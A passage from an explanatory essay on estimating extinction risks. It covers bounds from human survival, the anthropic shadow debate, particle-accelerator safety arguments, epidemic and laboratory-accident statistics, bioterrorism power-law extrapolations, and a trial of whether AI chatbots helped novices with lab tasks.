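| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| An older fossil from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

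The 10% is the chance of such a long record if the risk were 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the risk is that high, which also depends on the prior. Someone who began by thinking that a risk of 1 in 87,000 and a risk near zero were equally likely should now give the higher one about 9%. Someone who began 90% sure of the higher one should still give it 47%. Survival can show only that the risk is probably below some limit, not what the risk is, because a risk of zero would fit the record best.

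Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their limits against other species. The highest extinction rate they found for mammals is equivalent to a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. There have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. These figures are consistent with the limits based on 200,000 years of human survival. The tightest limit, 1 in 870,000 a year, has weaker support because the highest mammal rate exceeds it. That limit also treats the whole genus *Homo* as a single survivor, although several of its species died out.

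Volcanoes come closest to exceeding the limit. According to one recent estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material occur once every 17,000 years, so our ancestors may have lived through about a dozen. The largest of the past two million years was Toba, in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it nearly wiped out humanity, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that people in South Africa thrived before and after it. Most other great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time.

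The limit applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen since our ancestors faced them. Some natural risks have probably fallen, since there are now far more people, living in more places. But nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens did not exist 100,000 years ago, so humanity's survival then is no evidence about how dangerous they are. The limit is still somewhat useful for hazards that are partly natural, such as a new disease spread by air travel or an asteroid impact that a government mistakes for a nuclear attack. For example, anyone who claims that a natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year has to explain how modern conditions raised the risk at least fourteenfold.

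Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. They take Kennedy's estimate of the odds of nuclear war in 1962, at least one in three, and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction. That gives a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction for that year, more than four times their most cautious limit on the yearly natural risk. The result depends heavily on the one-in-a-thousand assumption, and they admit that estimates of man-made risk rely far more on speculation than estimates of natural risk.

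The limit also applies only to the risk of extinction, not to the risk of a permanent collapse of civilisation, because civilisation did not exist for most of the 200,000 years.

### The anthropic shadow

If humanity had died out, nobody would be here to study the record. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this observation selection effect makes past disasters look rarer than they were. The title is the paper's term for the part of history that no survivor could observe.

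Their main example can be worked through with 1,000 imaginary planets like Earth. Each has a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption in a given period, and the ancestors of intelligent life survive only one such eruption in ten. About 500 planets have no eruption, and only 50 of the other 500 still produce observers. That leaves 550 planets with observers, who find traces of an eruption on 50 of them, or 9%. The true chance of an eruption was 50%, 5.5 times as high.

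This factor is larger for deadlier events. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues held that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history. They thought the effect mattered less for threats such as asteroids and exploding stars, for which astronomers have evidence from beyond Earth.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to measure how far this could distort their result. They assumed that some further step, such as language or science, had to follow the appearance of modern humans before anyone could study the past. If extinction usually came quickly, the few lineages that reached this step would mostly have reached it early. For instance, if extinction took 1,000 years on average and the step took a million, the survivors would typically have needed only about 1,000 years. Humanity's record of survival is much longer than that. In this model, the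 correction moves the limit of 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000 at most, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 50,000.

The correction is much larger if observers can never appear early. If they always took about 200,000 years to appear, every observer would find that their species had survived at least that long, even if extinction was a constant danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed delay is implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe, so the timing evidently varied.

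In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues that no correction is needed, because what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on whether we could have had different evidence. He compares two ways of studying people who eat a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians, the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack shows nothing about the diet. If the researcher picks ten young people and they all live to 100, that shows a good deal about the diet. Those who believe in the shadow treat humanity like the centenarians, as though someone had chosen us because we survived.

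Thomas thinks they take survival for granted and forget that it is evidence too. Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either 50% or 1 in 11, and nine in ten eruptions are fatal. People find that they have survived eleven periods with exactly one eruption.

| | If the chance is 50% | If the chance is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% |
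| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

Given that humanity survived, the single eruption favours the higher figure by about four to one, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But survival itself favours the lower figure by 280 to one. Together, they favour the lower figure of 1 in 11, exactly the frequency people observed, by about 72 to one. The share of eruptions that are fatal doesn't affect this result, because once we know how many eruptions there were, the chance of surviving them is the same on both hypotheses.

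Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history. No eruption on Earth could have prevented her existence, so she has no anthropic shadow to correct for and can use our long survival as evidence that the risk is low. A human who knows the same facts differs from her only in knowing "I am the human", and Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

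Thomas expects some philosophers to reject one step because, on some theories, learning which person you are should make you favour worlds with fewer people. A similar idea lies behind the doomsday argument. If such a theory is right, even the Martian might have to adjust her estimate, because fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live. Thomas replies that ordinary reasoning about chances, such as judging a coin from many tosses, should not depend on how many people exist. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, also recommend using all the evidence a person has, though they apply the idea to life on other planets.

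*A Pin and a Balloon* suggests, based on the anthropic shadow, that a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts an over-inflated balloon. The argument assumes that survival was a fluke, but if Thomas is right, long survival is evidence that it was not. Even in the model that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues built to test the shadow's effect, the upper limit on the natural extinction rate changes by less than a factor of two unless observers almost never appear early.

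### Particle accelerators and cosmic rays

Physics disasters stood eighth on Bostrom's list, and no past cases exist to count. Worries about them grew around 2000, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), and again before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened at CERN, near Geneva. These machines smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Critics feared three kinds of accident:

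- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space might not be in its most stable state. A violent enough collision could tip it into a more stable one, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- **Strangelets.** A collision might produce a clump of "strange matter", which contains a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. If such clumps were stable and negatively charged, one might absorb ordinary atoms until it had converted the whole planet.
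- **Black holes.** A collision might create a microscopic black hole that sank into the Earth and slowly consumed it.

All three depend on speculative physics. The usual reassurance is that the Earth and the Moon have survived billions of years of being hit by cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, many of them with more energy than any accelerator can produce. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first made this argument about vacuum decay in 1983.

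The argument from survival needs more care when applied to strangelets. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, anything it produces keeps moving fast and may pass straight through. Two beams that collide head-on in an accelerator can leave debris almost at rest, with far more time to react with surrounding matter. Physicists therefore had to make assumptions about how strangelets would form and move. Brookhaven's safety report used the Moon's survival to calculate upper limits on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion depending on the assumptions.

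In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent objected to how scientists presented these figures. He pointed out that the first version of the report included a limit of about 1 in 10,000 and described it as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Such remarks were removed after he criticised them. Another group obtained a limit of 1 in 50 million over the ten years, which, with six billion people alive, still allows an expected 120 deaths. Kent argued that, by the standards of radiation hazard policy, the risk would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year (one in a thousand trillion), even without counting future generations.

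Like the limit from human survival, these figures are upper bounds, and the true risk may be zero. Kent himself stresses the difference between the two. The Brookhaven physicists also had theoretical reasons to think dangerous strangelets could not exist, and they relied mainly on those reasons in their revised report.

### The Earth's late birth

Vacuum decay poses a special problem for the cosmic-ray argument because nobody could observe it and survive. A planet that had turned into strange matter would still exert gravity on its neighbours, and astronomers would notice if stars kept disappearing, but a bubble of decaying vacuum would arrive at the speed of light, without warning. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom therefore argued that the Earth's survival could not rule out frequent vacuum decay, and looked for evidence that did not depend on that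 survival.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate how often cosmic catastrophes occur. Many habitable planets formed earlier. In a simplified example, equal numbers of planets form 5 billion and 9 billion years after the Big Bang, and life takes equally long to evolve on each. If destruction strikes any given region once per billion years on average, the later planets' region must survive four billion years longer, which has a probability of e^(−4), or about 1 in 55. Almost all observers would therefore live on the early planets, and the Earth's late formation would be a surprising coincidence. This makes such frequent destruction unlikely.

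Tegmark and Bostrom used a realistic model of planet formation to conclude, at 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes strike less than about once every billion years. The Brookhaven report had suggested that nature triggers the relevant events at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore divided that limit by 1,000 and put the yearly accelerator risk below one in a trillion, which they called reassuringly small.

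Kent disputed both steps. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, he pointed out that an asteroid can't destroy a planet that has not formed yet. For most hazards, then, a planet that forms late needs no extra luck, and its formation date is not evidence of how common those hazards are. Vacuum decay is different because it would ruin a region of space whether or not a planet was there. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes. They use the formation date only for vacuum decay and rely on surviving planets and old stars for the other hazards.

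Kent's other objection is harder to answer. On its most cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven report showed only that accelerators were ten times safer than nature, which would raise the upper limit on the risk to one in ten billion a year. Physicists thought those assumptions unlikely, but nobody had shown that their probability was anywhere near as low as one in a trillion.

Thomas thinks it is unnecessary to use the date the Earth formed. If survival is ordinary evidence, the formula can use the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang directly. At 95% confidence, this gives an average of at least 4.5 billion years between such events, compared with 2.5 billion by Tegmark and Bostrom's method.

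### When the safety argument may be wrong

Some of the tiny probabilities quoted in this debate have no published calculation behind them. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower. Kent found no such figure in the scientific report on the danger. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, although physicists have never published odds for one.

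Even a careful calculation has a limit of this kind. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the condition that its own argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen in either case, so its probability is the sum of two parts:

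P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Applying that to each part gives

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. The report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of disaster:

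P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The answer is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Many flawed papers never reach that point. Errors can also enter at several levels:

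- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within.
- **Model.** In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons of energy, when its designers had expected four to eight. They understood the physics but had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

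Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. One of the strangelet analyses had about 30 steps, and even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that the analysis was flawed. Ord and colleagues also consider it a proven flaw that RHIC's safety case ignored an observation selection effect until Tegmark and Bostrom pointed it out. If Thomas is right, ignoring the effect was not a flaw. The mistakes Kent found in how the physicists described their limits are a less disputable example.

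The formula gives good grounds for distrusting one in a billion, but it cannot supply a replacement, because nobody knows P(X | not A). With the same report and the same one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the answer could be almost anything:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Certain | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
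| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If a physicist makes an algebra mistake while showing that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, the mistake does not make dropping it dangerous. Ord and colleagues discuss the same example and reply that, without a plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world. They thereby concede that P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, depends on what else we know about the hazard.

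They are less cautious about the LHC. If society would tolerate an expected 1,000 deaths from the machine, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the risk from an error in the safety argument must stay below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw, P(X | not A), must be below 0.15%. They call it overly bold to assume so low a value without a substantive argument. The lack of such an argument is a reason to ask physicists for further work, but it isn't evidence that the value is above 0.15%. The LHC's record since it began operating in late 2009 adds little. Even seventeen uninterrupted years without disaster would count against a yearly risk above about 1 in 7 only as strongly as humanity's survival counts against a yearly risk of natural extinction above 1 in 87,000.

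More arguments can shrink the unknown part, provided they do not all fail together. As Ord and colleagues describe, Steven Giddings and Mangano built their 2008 case for the LHC's safety in layers, each of which matters only if the earlier ones fail. Several theories imply that microscopic black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that the Earth could stop. Stable, neutral black holes would either take longer to consume the Earth than it has left to exist or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

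Correcting for possible error matters only for very small probabilities. A one in a thousand chance of error hardly changes an estimate of 10%, and it lowers estimates close to 100%. One figure from the survival record is small enough to be affected. At a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had less than a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years. That figure assumes that the risk was constant and that the fossil dates are right. Nobody can be 99.9999% sure of both, so nobody should be that sure that the yearly risk was below 1 in 14,000. Still, the fossils of other species make a natural risk that high very hard to believe.

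## Pathogen odds from outbreaks, laboratory accidents and extrapolation

On Bostrom's list, a genetically engineered pathogen is fifth and natural disease is ninth. Historians have recorded hundreds of natural epidemics, and laboratories have reported enough accidental infections to give a rough accident rate. But no deliberate attack is known to have started a pandemic, and no pandemic has come close to killing everyone. Every estimate of extinction from disease therefore includes at least one step for which nobody has data.

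### Epidemics since 1600

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, collected records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They stopped in 1945 because vaccines and effective drugs ended many later epidemics, and they wanted to study how diseases behave without them. They also left out diseases that are still active, such as HIV and COVID-19. They measured each epidemic by its intensity:

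deaths ÷ (world population × duration in years)

The Spanish flu pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed an estimated 32 million people, or 5.7 per thousand people per year. No other epidemic on the list had as high a death rate.

Marani and colleagues knew the death toll and duration of 182 epidemics, and they fitted a curve to the intensities. On that curve, the share of epidemics that reach at least i deaths per thousand people per year is

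0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) ÷ 0.0113)^(−1/1.40)

The 0.38 is the share of recorded epidemics above a very low threshold, 0.001 deaths per thousand per year. The 1.40 and the 0.0113 come from the fit. For the Spanish flu, with i at 5.7, this gives

0.38 × 707^(−0.714) ≈ 0.0035, or about 1 epidemic in 285

A yearly probability also depends on how many epidemics start each year, which has varied ninefold since 1600. Around 1918, the chance of an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu was 1.1% a year, or once in 91 years. At the 2000 to 2019 rate of new epidemics, it was 0.25% a year, or once in 400 years. According to *Pandemic risk*, insurance-industry modellers put the chance of an influenza outbreak on the scale of 1918 at 0.5% to 1% a year. The two methods are quite different, but their estimates are within a factor of four of each other.

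Marani and colleagues also applied the curve to COVID-19, which at the time was killing about 2.5 million people a year. They expect an epidemic that intense about once in 59 years. Lockdowns and other measures kept the death toll down, and modellers estimated that in some countries it would otherwise have been up to eight times as high. An epidemic eight times as intense should come about once in 209 years, so a person who lives to 100 has a 38% chance of seeing one:

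1 − (1 − 1/209)^100 ≈ 0.38

If environmental change made new diseases emerge three times as often, which they think could happen within decades, the chance would rise to 76%.

### Why the curve cannot give a chance of extinction

Epidemic intensity has what statisticians call a heavy tail. On the curve that Marani and colleagues fitted, severe epidemics become only about five times rarer with each tenfold increase in intensity. Height, by contrast, has a thin tail, since some adults are 10% taller than average but nobody is ten times as tall.

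With a tail this heavy, a single event can outweigh all the others. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* criticises a widely cited estimate that outbreaks since 1918 have killed an average of 3.3 million people a year, after adjusting for population growth. The Spanish flu alone raises that average almost tenfold. The fitted curve has no finite average, so the recorded average would tend to keep rising as a longer record included rarer and larger epidemics.

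In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended their work to pandemics that kill most of the world's population. They estimated that such a pandemic now occurs more often than once every 12,000 years on average, even on the optimistic assumption that a vaccine or treatment starts to reach people within a year.

That estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. To kill everyone within a year, a disease would need an intensity of 1,000 deaths per thousand people, 175 times that of the Spanish flu. Intensity also measures how fast people die rather than how many die in total, so a disease that killed half of humanity in six months and then disappeared would have the same intensity as one that killed everyone in a year.

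There are also biological reasons to doubt that the curve continues to extinction. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) note that a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and get past every treatment and precaution. There is also often a trade-off in natural diseases between deadliness and spread. But they do not rule extinction out. Disease has wiped out a species of rat on Christmas Island, and the Western Abenaki lost 98% of their population after European diseases reached North America. Such collapses were most likely when several new diseases arrived at once. A 98% loss worldwide would still leave about 160 million people alive.

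The long survival of our species puts an upper bound on the natural risk of extinction in the past, but that bound applies today only if the risk has not risen. Earlier researchers found almost no pandemics in history that killed tens or hundreds of millions of people, and concluded that such pandemics were rare. Manheim (2018) makes a related objection to these estimates in *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, arguing that selection biases affect the historical data and that the underlying risk changes over time. For example, a disease that destroyed an isolated people 5,000 years ago may have left no written trace, while the same disease today could travel by plane.

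Manheim concludes that the probability of a very large natural pandemic is more uncertain than the record suggests, but he does not show that it is high. He also questions the assumption that natural pandemics deserve less attention than engineered ones because they are less likely to be extreme.

### Laboratory accidents

In the early 2010s, virologists created strains of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, animals that often stand in for humans in influenza research. They hoped to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. Critics feared that one of the new strains would escape and cause one itself. Both sides estimated the risk by multiplying the same quantities:

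infections per laboratory-year × chance that an infection spreads out of control × deaths in the resulting pandemic

The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the chance that a laboratory infection would start a pandemic. American accident reports from 2004 to 2010 recorded four infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, over 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year). That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year. They put the chance that an infection would spread uncontrollably at 5% to 60%, which gives a pandemic risk of about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they called for a halt to such research.

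They thought a pandemic of this kind could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. *Gain-of-Function Research* gives their result as 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The lower figure represents a 1 in 1,000 chance of 2 million deaths, so in almost every year there would be none. Both figures use the higher probability of 0.1%. With 0.01%, the lower figure would be 200.

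The virologist Ron Fouchier, who ran some of these experiments at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, started from the same accident reports and reached a very different answer. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he estimated the risk per person with access to the laboratory.

| Step | Value used | Yearly probability per person after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Infection with a virus: none in 70,000 person-years | Below 1 in 70,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
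| Stricter containment and training | Divide by 10 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Vaccinated staff | Multiply by 0.35 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | Multiply by 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Spread to others | 5% to 60% | 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | Divide by 100 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Quarantine | Divide by 100 | 5 × 10⁻¹³ to 6 × 10⁻¹² |
| Strain spreads less well than pandemic flu | Divide by 2 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ to 3 × 10⁻¹² |

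Ten people had access to his laboratory, so the highest figure is multiplied by ten to give 3 × 10⁻¹¹ a year. That is one escape that spreads every 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. His estimate is 30 to 40 million times lower than that of Lipsitch and Inglesby. A different starting rate accounts for a factor of about 14, and three round numbers in his table (10, 100 and 100) account for a factor of 100,000.

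Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected to almost every step. The lack of viral infections in the American reports does not show that the expected number for the whole period was below one, because an average of three would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none. Infections had also occurred in high-containment laboratories in several other countries. A person with access to a laboratory may spend little time there. At one American research institute, staff had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about a 1% chance per year of full-time work (roughly 2,000 hours).

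They called the first factor of 10 "arbitrary". Many workers in the original records already had vaccines and drugs, so counting that protection again would understate the risk. They thought vaccines and drugs would reduce the spread from an infected worker by a factor of five to eight, not 100, and only if someone noticed the infection in time.

An unnoticed infection defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose quarantine cuts spread a hundredfold when people know about an infection, but one infection in ten goes unnoticed. The share of the risk that remains is

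0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.11

so quarantine reduces the risk by a factor of about nine. The worker with the unnoticed infection would not receive antiviral drugs either. Fouchier multiplied the two benefits as if each safeguard would work whether or not the other did. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff took dangerous material out of containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless. Precautions in the original laboratory could not protect people elsewhere.

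Fouchier has a fair point about the starting rate, which comes from ordinary laboratories working with many kinds of pathogen. Lipsitch and Inglesby agree that an estimate should take some account of extra precautions. Fouchier adds that a decade of influenza transmission studies had produced no recorded infections. American laboratories filed 639 release reports between 2004 and 2010. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, eleven of these involved an infection, and none of the infected people died or passed the disease on.

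Laboratory infections have spread elsewhere, however. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including a smallpox outbreak linked to a British university and three SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Asia. An estimate of one escape in 33 billion years is also far smaller than the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg found the same problem in safety reports on particle accelerators.

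Small yearly risks add up across laboratories. As of 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu strains modified to spread through the air between mammals. Over ten years, Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate would imply a 1.4% to 13% chance of a pandemic from these laboratories, while Fouchier's would imply at most 1 in 240 million. These are chances of a pandemic, not of extinction, and even the worst case that Lipsitch and Inglesby considered, 1.4 billion deaths, would have left four in five people alive.

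### Deliberate attacks

Between 1915 and 2000, states used or may have used biological weapons 18 times, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie. The deadliest attack for which they give a figure caused an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people in China. A review they cite found 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. The only deaths were the five caused by the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States.

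"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" estimates the risk from pathogens in three ways, because no attack on record resembles one that could kill everyone. The first uses an informal survey at a 2008 conference, where participants' median estimate was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100.

They then used a detailed assessment of research on dangerous pathogens, which put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an American laboratory accident at 0.002% to 0.1%. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world, on the assumption that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. That gives a yearly chance of 0.016% to 0.8% that such research causes a pandemic. Finally, they assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential disaster. For the top of the range:

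0.008 × 0.0001 = 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year

They admit that the 1 in 10,000 figure is "somewhat arbitrary" but consider it very conservative. The figure also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation, so the result is not strictly an estimate of extinction.

Their last approach extended the pattern of deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks to events that would kill billions.

| Approach | Risk per year | Risk per century |
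|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | Not given | 1 in 50 (by 2100) |
| Research accidents and misuse | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Extrapolation from wars | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 20,000 |
| Extrapolation from terrorism | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 7,000 |

The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted to compare the value of preventing different kinds of biological threat, and described their estimates as rough guesses. They also list a survey figure of 1 in 2,000, but it comes from a question about natural pandemics.

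### Extrapolating with a power law

The extrapolation assumes that deaths follow a power law, in which the share of attacks that kill at least n people is n raised to a fixed negative power:

share of attacks = n^(−a)

The exponent a determines how quickly large attacks become rare. Earlier research had put it at about 0.5 for terrorism with chemical and biological weapons. On that basis, one deadly attack in 10 kills at least 100 people, one in 100 kills at least 10,000, and one in 1,000 kills at least a million. For 5 billion deaths:

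(5,000,000,000)^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014, or 1 in 71,000

Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack this large would eventually lead to extinction, for example through the breakdown of society. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or about 1 in 710,000.

For wars, they used an exponent of 0.41, based on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997. About one war in 10,000 would then kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed a new war every two years, with biological weapons responsible for a tenth of the very largest ones and extinction following in a tenth of those cases:

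0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year

Small changes in the exponent greatly change the estimate when the extrapolation is this long. The table varies only the exponent and keeps their other assumptions about terrorism.

| Exponent | Share of attacks that kill over 5 billion | Yearly risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 in 7,600 | 1 in 76,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 71,000 | 1 in 710,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 660,000 | 1 in 6.6 million |
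| 0.7 | 1 in 6.2 million | 1 in 62 million |
| 1.0 | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion |

The bioterrorism record is little help in choosing between these rows. The deadliest attack in it killed five people, and the calculation extrapolates to one a billion times as deadly. An exponent that fits poisonings and anthrax letters might not fit a contagious disease, which keeps killing people after the attack ends.

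The power law also has no upper limit. Taken literally, it implies that 79% of the attacks that kill more than 5 billion people would kill more than 8 billion, or nearly everyone alive. The power law must stop holding somewhere before that point, but we can't tell where from data on small attacks. Marani and colleagues used deaths per year partly to avoid assuming what happens as deaths approach the size of the world population.

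Assuming one attack a year also raises the estimate. The power law covers only attacks that killed at least one person, but the yearly count includes hoaxes, threats and attacks that harmed nobody. Only one of the 42 recorded bioterrorism incidents killed anyone. Counting only deadly attacks would cut the yearly risk about fortyfold, to roughly 1 in 30 million.

The estimates could also be too low. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that their historical data leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced weapons much easier to build. They did not include it in their calculations because the arguments for it would be far more contentious. They mention Martin Rees's figure of 50% but treat it as the chance of extinction, although Rees was estimating the chance that civilisation survives.

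### Whether AI helps beginners

AI chatbots could make biological weapons easier to build if they gave beginners skills that normally take years of training. By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models helped beginners in a real laboratory.

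They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted five tasks that represented parts of the work of making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

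The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out an effect either. The success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

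On the separate tasks, the AI group did somewhat better, with a higher success rate on four of the five. The gap was clearest on one task, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also got further on average, even when they did not finish. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

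In a separate survey, specialists and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) had predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Both actual rates were much lower, and the predicted gap did not appear. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the study, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

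The trial does not test the worst case. It excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project, so success in it does not mean that a person could make a weapon. People more skilled with AI might get more help from it, though, and specialised biology tools could help them further. The models are also more than a year old, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026.

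A reliable measure of how much AI helps would determine only part of the extinction estimate. If AI made attacks 1.4 times as frequent, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's terrorism figure would rise from 1.4 to 2 in a million per year. Changing the exponent from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the figure more than ninefold. AI might have a larger effect if it changed who attempts an attack or how deadly the worst attacks could be, but the trial did not measure either.

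### The chance that a pandemic kills everyone

The laboratory accident rate, the number of recorded attacks and the success rates in the trial all come from observations, even where people disagree about which observations to use. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie chose the chance that a very deadly pandemic would end in extinction without observations. They used 1 in 10,000 for pandemics caused by research and 1 in 10 for attacks that kill more than 5 billion people, and had no past cases to check either number against.

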